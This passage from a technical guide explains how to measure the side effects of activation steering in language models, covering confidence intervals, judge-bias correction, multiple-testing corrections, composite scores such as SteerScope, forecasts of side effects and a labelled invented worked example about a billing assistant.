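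The right interval also depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's exact questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. NIST's summary of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. To claim that steering harms arithmetic in general, researchers need the interval for the second measure, which is wider.

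### The examples behind the steering vector

A different set of examples gives a slightly different steering vector, which may do more or less damage. Bhandari and Wade used a new vector in each of their five runs and included the variation between runs in their intervals.

Suppose five vectors for the same behaviour lower a model's score by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 points. The mean drop is 3 points and the standard error is 1.05. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 0.1 to 5.9 points. Testing each vector on thousands more questions would not narrow it much if the vectors differ. The interval is for the average drop across vectors built by this method. Someone who plans to deploy a single vector should test that vector, because its drop could be well above the average. The fifth vector, for example, might be a poor choice.

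The best steering strength, α, can also depend on the number of examples used to build the vector. For a vegan persona, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that vectors from small sets of examples worked best at low α, while those from larger sets kept improving at higher α. A fair comparison therefore requires choosing α separately for each vector so that all of them produce the same target effect.

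### When a judge makes different mistakes

More questions don't correct a biased judge. They only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Suppose an LLM judge accepts 95% of correct replies from both models. It accepts 10% of the unsteered model's wrong replies but 35% of the steered model's, perhaps because steering makes them sound more confident. If a is the true accuracy, s the share of correct replies the judge accepts and f the share of wrong replies it accepts, then

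judged accuracy = s × a + f × (1 − a)

If steering lowers true accuracy from 80% to 74%, accuracy as scored by the judge rises from 78.0% to 79.4%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and f from replies that people have also graded, then solves for the true accuracy:

a = (judged accuracy − f) / (s − f)

With f = 0.35, this recovers 74% for the steered model. But if the researcher measured f only on unsteered replies and used 0.10 for both models, the steered model's corrected accuracy would be 81.6%, which is worse than no correction.

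*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with two different models answering biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. A method that used human grades for each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result.

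*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. For steering, that means grading a sample of replies from each condition, mixed so that the graders don't know which are steered. The sample also needs enough wrong replies to estimate how often the automated judge accepts them. If people grade 200 steered replies and find 52 wrong, an estimated acceptance rate of 35% has a 95% interval of about ±13 percentage points.

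### Many benchmarks, and losses hidden in an average

If steering harms performance on none of 20 independent benchmarks, testing each at the 5% level still gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. Holm's method keeps that chance at or below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags.

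For four benchmarks with p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, Holm's method flags only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first three. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for possible damage, where missing a real loss may be worse than running an extra test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison the researcher ran, including those left out of the final report.

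These corrections make it harder to detect a loss, so a researcher can't use them to argue that steering is safe. To claim that steering lowers scores by less than 3 points on every benchmark, a researcher has to run an equivalence test on each one. These tests need no correction, because the claim already requires all of them to pass. But if steering is harmless and each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, all ten will pass only 11% of the time, so each test needs more questions.

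Averaging the benchmarks avoids this problem but can hide a serious loss. If accuracy falls by 20 points in one of ten equally large subjects and stays the same in the others, the average falls by only 2 points. In one compressed model that Kübler and colleagues tested, accuracy over six benchmarks fell by 0.11 points, which was not significant (p = 0.21). Their "max drop" test compares the most convincing drop on any one benchmark with the largest that chance would produce across all six. For this model, it gave p = 0.014, which suggests a loss on at least one benchmark.

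A subject with 100 questions is usually too small for its own equivalence test. With reversals on 14% of questions, the 90% interval is about ±6 points, which can't fit inside a 3-point margin. If the steered model will answer medical questions, the researcher should collect about a thousand of them before the test instead of relying on the few in a general benchmark.

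## Combining results when the measures disagree

A researcher may find that fluency held steady under an intervention, while word-problem accuracy fell and refusals went up. Averaging these results into one score can hide the loss that matters most, even though it makes the decision about whether to use the intervention look easy.

### SteerScope's composite score

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduces SteerScope, a set of 15 measures for comparing steering methods. One measures the target effect and eleven measure side effects. The other three cover how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training examples. The researchers compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen methods change activations, two use prompting, and two use fine-tuning. The task was to bring a given concept into the model's replies, and most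 methods were tested on 500 concepts. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

| Area | Side-effect measures |
|---|---|
| Language | Fluency and relevance to the instruction, each rated from 0 to 2 |
| Abilities | MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), the easiest level of MATH, and IFEval |
| Truthfulness | Two-option TruthfulQA |
| Social bias | Two scores from the BBQ benchmark, one for questions that the text leaves open and one for questions that it settles |
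| Safety | Share of harmful requests that get an unsafe reply, and share of harmless requests that the model refuses |

To combine these, the researchers divide each change by the measure's range, which is 2 for the two ratings and 1 for everything else:

d = (unsteered score − steered score) / range

For measures where a lower score is better, such as bias, they reverse the subtraction. A positive d always means that steering made things worse. The composite is the plain average:

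composite = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.4, for example, d is 0.25, which adds 0.023 to the composite.

No activation method had a larger target effect than the study's main prompting method without also having a larger composite cost. The prompting method uses a large language model to write an instruction for each concept. A-PSR, one of the strongest activation methods, is a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the smaller model, with a composite cost of 0.11, and by 1.30 points in the larger one, with a composite cost of 0.12.

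Someone who needs a larger effect than prompting gives may still choose A-PSR and accept its larger side effects. The comparison may also understate how well methods that act at one layer can work. The researchers used layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller one and halfway through the larger one, and another layer might have suited some methods better.

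### What an average conceals

A composite of 0.11 could mean that every measure fell by 11% of its range, or that two fell by 60% while the other nine stayed the same.

Gains can also cancel losses. Suppose steering reduces unsafe replies to harmful requests from 30% to 10% but raises refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 25%. The two changes add up to zero, even though the model now refuses a quarter of harmless requests.

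A broken model can improve on some measures. If it answers the bias questions at random, it favours no group, and if it writes gibberish, it gives no useful help with harmful requests. These improvements would lower its composite cost.

Equal weights don't give the measures equal influence. A model that scores 60% on two-option TruthfulQA loses only 10 points if steering reduces it to guessing, which adds 0.009 to the composite. Relevance can fall from nearly 2 to 0, which adds about 0.09. Five of the eleven measures are also based on how the model scores listed answers, so they may miss damage that builds up as the model writes.

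Averaging over behaviours can also hide a poor result on one of them. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, steering the larger Llama model to be motivational left accuracy at 36.3%, about half the average for all 14 behaviours.

The separate scores from SteerScope are more informative than its composite. These come from a test of the smaller model with 50 of the concepts, so the gains differ slightly from those above:

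| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with an instruction written for each concept | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Prompting, with one fixed instruction | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| LoReFT, which learns a small set of directions to change | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| Difference in means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

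Relevance fell about seven times as much as fluency with A-PSR, and eleven times as much as fluency with LoReFT. A researcher who checked only fluency would have missed most of the change.

The second row suggests one reason. The fixed instruction tells the model to include the concept even if it is unrelated to the question or makes no sense. Relevance therefore falls when the model follows the instruction, without any change to its activations. Some of A-PSR's lost relevance may also come from the concept displacing the topic. Difference-in-means steering looks more like general damage, because it lost as much fluency as relevance and barely expressed the concept.

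Rankings of the methods also differed between side-effect measures. They agreed less in the smaller model, and the researchers suggest this is because it does so badly on some tests that its score has little room to fall. Even in the larger model, the ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated only weakly with most of the others, and sometimes negatively.

### How weights change a verdict

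To test whether the result depended on weighting the measures equally, the researchers drew a million random sets of weights and recalculated the composite for each. When every set of weights was equally likely, in at least 99.8% of draws no method beat the main prompting method on both intended effect and combined side effects. When the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, the share fell to 88.6% for the smaller model and 92.1% for the larger one. The finding is therefore solid if all eleven side effects matter to the reader, but less so if only one or two do.

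Choices between two activation methods can be much more sensitive. In the 9-billion-parameter model, S-PSR (the single-layer version of A-PSR) and HyperSteer (which generates a steering vector from a written description) had almost the same target effect, so their costs are easy to compare:

| | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Average loss, equal weights | Average loss, 20% relevance and 80% fluency |
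|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-PSR | 1.223 | 0.326 | 0.142 | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| HyperSteer | 1.246 | 0.442 | 0.092 | 0.267 | 0.162 |

S-PSR is better than HyperSteer if relevance gets more than about 30% of the weight, and worse if it gets less. The right weight depends on what the model is for, so it can't be determined from the data.

The way of averaging matters too. AxBench combines its three ratings, for the concept (C), relevance (R) and fluency (F), with a harmonic mean:

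overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. A reply with ratings of 2, 0 and 2 has an ordinary average of 1.33 but an overall score of 0, so good English can't make up for ignoring the question. On this score A-PSR beat the main prompting method in both models, with gains of 0.95 against 0.84 in one and 1.18 against 1.03 in the other. The score rises with a stronger target effect and leaves out nine of the eleven side effects, so the same method can win on it but not on the composite.

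Someone choosing an intervention for a particular use can avoid most of these problems by setting a separate limit for each ability the use requires, as Raj did with three benchmarks. A composite score still helps narrow down a long list of methods, provided the researcher fixes the weights before seeing the results and publishes the separate scores.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

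Even eleven measures can miss the behaviour that a particular vector changes most. Ong and colleagues tried to predict such changes from the unsteered model.

To check the predictions, they first measured actual side effects in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They listed 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions and correcting misconceptions, of which 47 to 52 responded reliably to steering, depending on the model. They ran the steering vector for each of these responsive behaviours at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a larger model rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect is how steeply a behaviour's rating rises or falls as the strength increases.

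Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. A typical side effect moved the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of steering strengths. For nearly all vectors, that range stopped before perplexity had risen by more than 20%, so a perplexity check might well have passed the text in which these changes occurred.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

In this study, the cosine similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions of the measure explained 23%. Researchers often compare vectors by cosine similarity and assume that similar vectors have similar effects.

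Symmetric measures such as similarity give a single number for each pair of behaviours, so they can't predict both side effects when steering towards A affects B differently from how steering towards B affects A. The two effects often differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

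A vector's low similarity to the refusal direction also wasn't evidence that it would affect refusal less, because vectors closer to that direction didn't tend to have a larger measured effect.

### How the forecast works

The forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently, so it can give different answers for A to B and B to A. It has four steps:

1. Collect one or two thousand ordinary replies from the unsteered model. Record the activations at the layer where steering will act and at a layer four or five further on, and have a judge rate the replies.
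2. For each behaviour, train a linear probe r that predicts its rating from the activations at the later layer.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
4. For a steering vector v, calculate Wv, which estimates what the vector becomes by the later layer. The forecast is the dot product (Wv)·r.

Suppose v is (1, 0), W turns it into (0.5, 2), and the probe for some behaviour is (2, −1). The forecast is then 0.5 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = −1, a decrease. Comparing v with the probe directly would give 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2, an increase, because that comparison leaves out the layers in between, which can change a vector's effect.

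The rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39 for a vector whose side effects the method had never seen, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reasonably well. Among the tenth of side effects forecast to be largest, the forecast direction was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

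The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is less clear for direction alone. When Ong and colleagues compared the two methods on the same pairs, the forecast was ahead by 1 to 4 percentage points, which could be chance. The forecast is more practical, though, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, whereas cosine similarity needs a working steering vector for it.

The forecast is weaker at finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviours it ranked highest for a vector, 25% to 34% were among the largest tenth of measured side effects. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change under other vectors did better, at 42% to 54%. However, that method requires measuring those vectors first.

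It makes sense to choose further tests using both a standing list of behaviours and the forecast. A lab that often steers the same model can list the behaviours that many vectors disturb and test those every time. In Gemma 3 4B, several of the strongest side effects were on how often the model volunteers suggestions or gives examples. The forecast can add a few behaviours specific to the new vector, and the direction of change it predicts helps in writing the prompts. If the forecast is for fewer clarifying questions, the researcher should include requests with missing details, such as "Book me a flight."

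The forecast is not a good enough reason to skip a test. The 10% of side effects that it predicted would be largest included only 18% to 23% of those that actually were. It also predicts a judge's ratings of behaviour, not benchmark accuracy. Those ratings are uncertain too, because one human rater's agreement with the judge met the study's standard on only four of 15 behaviours.

### Four patterns of disagreement

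When two measures disagree, the disagreement itself often suggests what to test next.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent but wrong | The fluency score ignores content, or the parser misses correct answers | Sort the newly wrong replies by hand, then look for the first wrong step |
| Incoherent but good at multiple choice | The model chooses a letter before steering has changed many tokens | Ask the same questions with written working |
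| Small KL but changed answers | The change falls on a few tokens that decide the answer | Count changed tokens at the deciding position, and pair the answers by question |
| Sound in English only | The examples behind the vector, and the tests used to choose its strength, were all in English | Ask the same questions in other languages, and compare with the unsteered model in each |

When a model's output is fluent but wrong, the new behaviour itself may be causing the errors, much as the fixed instruction in SteerScope caused a loss of relevance. Comparing steering with a prompt that has the same target effect can check for this.

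**Multiple-choice scores and free replies can give different results.** Izawa and colleagues found that the MMLU scores of steered personas barely moved even after their replies had become incoherent. The two formats can also give different results for the target effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published steering vectors on two models. The refusal vector made the models much more likely to pick the refusing option, but no more likely to refuse in free replies. The sycophancy vector clearly increased sycophancy in free replies, but not on multiple-choice questions. A researcher who matches two methods by their multiple-choice effect may therefore be comparing methods with very different effects on real users.

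An altered model can have a small KL divergence from the original and still differ in which token it ranks most likely. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies and counted how often the most likely token changed. The count grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so a KL a hundred times smaller still left about a tenth as many changes. Depending on the model and the text, a KL of 0.01 nats meant changes at roughly 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens, or about 3 to 11 tokens in a 200-token solution.

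A related measure is easier to interpret. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

Its average over a text was usually close to the share of tokens that changed. But even an exact count of changed tokens doesn't show how the changes affect accuracy. Felicio removed weights from Gemma 3 4B in two ways that gave the same KL on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

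These results come mostly from compression, which disturbs predictions much as random noise would. A steering vector pushes every token in the same direction, so the relation between KL and changed tokens needs to be checked separately for steering.

The number of answers that change under steering can also be compared with the number that change when the unsteered model's prompts are edited in ways that keep their meaning. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool for making such edits. Replacing words with easily confused ones left average accuracy on a set of science questions almost unchanged, but around fifty answers changed in each model.

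SteerScope also tested its methods in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For the smaller model, it reports results for the 13 methods with a clear overall gain in English. Most kept their target effect in the other languages, but the loss of relevance grew for 11 of them and the loss of fluency for nine. HyperSteer's gain in concept rating, for example, stayed at about 0.80, while its loss of relevance rose from 0.343 to 0.721 and its loss of fluency from 0.156 to 0.446. Checking only whether steering still worked in Korean would have missed these larger losses.

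The larger model showed much the same pattern. Relevance fell more for 14 of 15 methods, and fluency fell more for ten. Prompting also lost more relevance in other languages, so changes to the activations aren't the only cause.

### A complete evaluation with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An energy company wants its assistant, which explains bills in English and Spanish, to sound warmer. A researcher builds a steering vector from English examples.

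Before any testing, the company asks for a warmth rating of at least 70 out of 100, up from 50. It also allows a loss of less than 3 percentage points on each test, because its staff could correct at most 30 extra wrong answers per thousand. The 90% interval for the loss has to stay below 3 points on every test, so the company doesn't need to choose weights to combine the tests.

On a separate set of prompts, warmth reaches 70 at α = 6. Mean fluency is 0.95 at that setting, versus 0.96 for the unsteered model. Repetition hasn't increased, and the KL divergence on unrelated prompts is only 0.02 nats. The vector would pass an evaluation that used only these screening measures.

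**Choosing tests.** The forecast predicts more elaborate replies, so the researcher decides to record their length and count how many reach the token limit. The main tests are bill calculations and facts about the company's tariffs, with multiple-choice exam questions as a general check. Each test has 1,000 questions:

| Test at α = 6 | Unsteered | Steered | Newly wrong | Newly right | 90% interval for the loss, in points |
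|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, letter only | 68.0% | 68.0% | 20 | 20 | −1.0 to 1.0 |
| Tariff facts, English | 88.0% | 87.5% | 30 | 25 | −0.7 to 1.7 |
| Bill calculations, English | 84.0% | 79.0% | 90 | 40 | 3.1 to 6.9 |
| Bill calculations, Spanish | 80.0% | 71.0% | 140 | 50 | 6.8 to 11.2 |

The average loss on the three English tests, including the exam questions, is 1.8 points, which looks acceptable. Adding the Spanish test raises it to 3.6. Under the company's rule, the choice of which tests to average doesn't matter, because each set of bill calculations fails on its own.

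In the log, steering changes only one token before each exam answer. The exam score also stays at 68% at α = 15, where the model's written replies are gibberish. The researcher therefore discards the exam result, which isn't evidence that steering is safe.

Next the researcher reads the 90 English calculations that were newly marked wrong. Of these, 40 have the wrong sum, 12 give the right total in words, which the parser missed, and 38 hit the token limit before reaching a total. The researcher fixes the parser and raises the limit for both models. All 12 answers the parser missed and 30 of the 38 unfinished replies are then marked right, and no other English marks change. In Spanish, the same corrections recover only 20 of the 140.

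**Comparing with a prompt.** The researcher also writes an instruction that produces the same warmth rating without steering:

| Bill calculations, after the corrections | Newly wrong | Newly right | Loss in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, English | 48 | 40 | 0.8 | −0.7 to 2.3 |
| Steering, Spanish | 120 | 50 | 7.0 | 4.9 to 9.1 |
| Instruction, English | 50 | 41 | 0.9 | −0.7 to 2.5 |
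| Instruction, Spanish | 51 | 39 | 1.2 | −0.4 to 2.8 |

Steering now passes in English. The researcher changed the marking after seeing the results, so they repeat the test on 1,000 new questions. Steering passes again, with a loss of 1.0 point (−0.6 to 2.6). The assistant would also need the higher token limit in daily use, or customers would get friendly replies cut off before the total.

Steering still clearly fails in Spanish. The replies read well, but most of the newly wrong ones contain arithmetic errors. Twenty random directions of the same length lower Spanish accuracy by 0.5 points on average and never by more than 1.8, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the loss. The instruction lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points, so warmth alone doesn't explain it either. At α = 3, the Spanish loss falls within the margin, but warmth reaches only 60.

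The instruction meets the warmth requirement and passes the bill calculations and the tariff test in both languages, so the company uses it and drops the steering vector. If the instruction had reached a warmth of only 60, the company could have steered the English assistant and left the Spanish one unsteered while the researcher built a new vector from Spanish examples.
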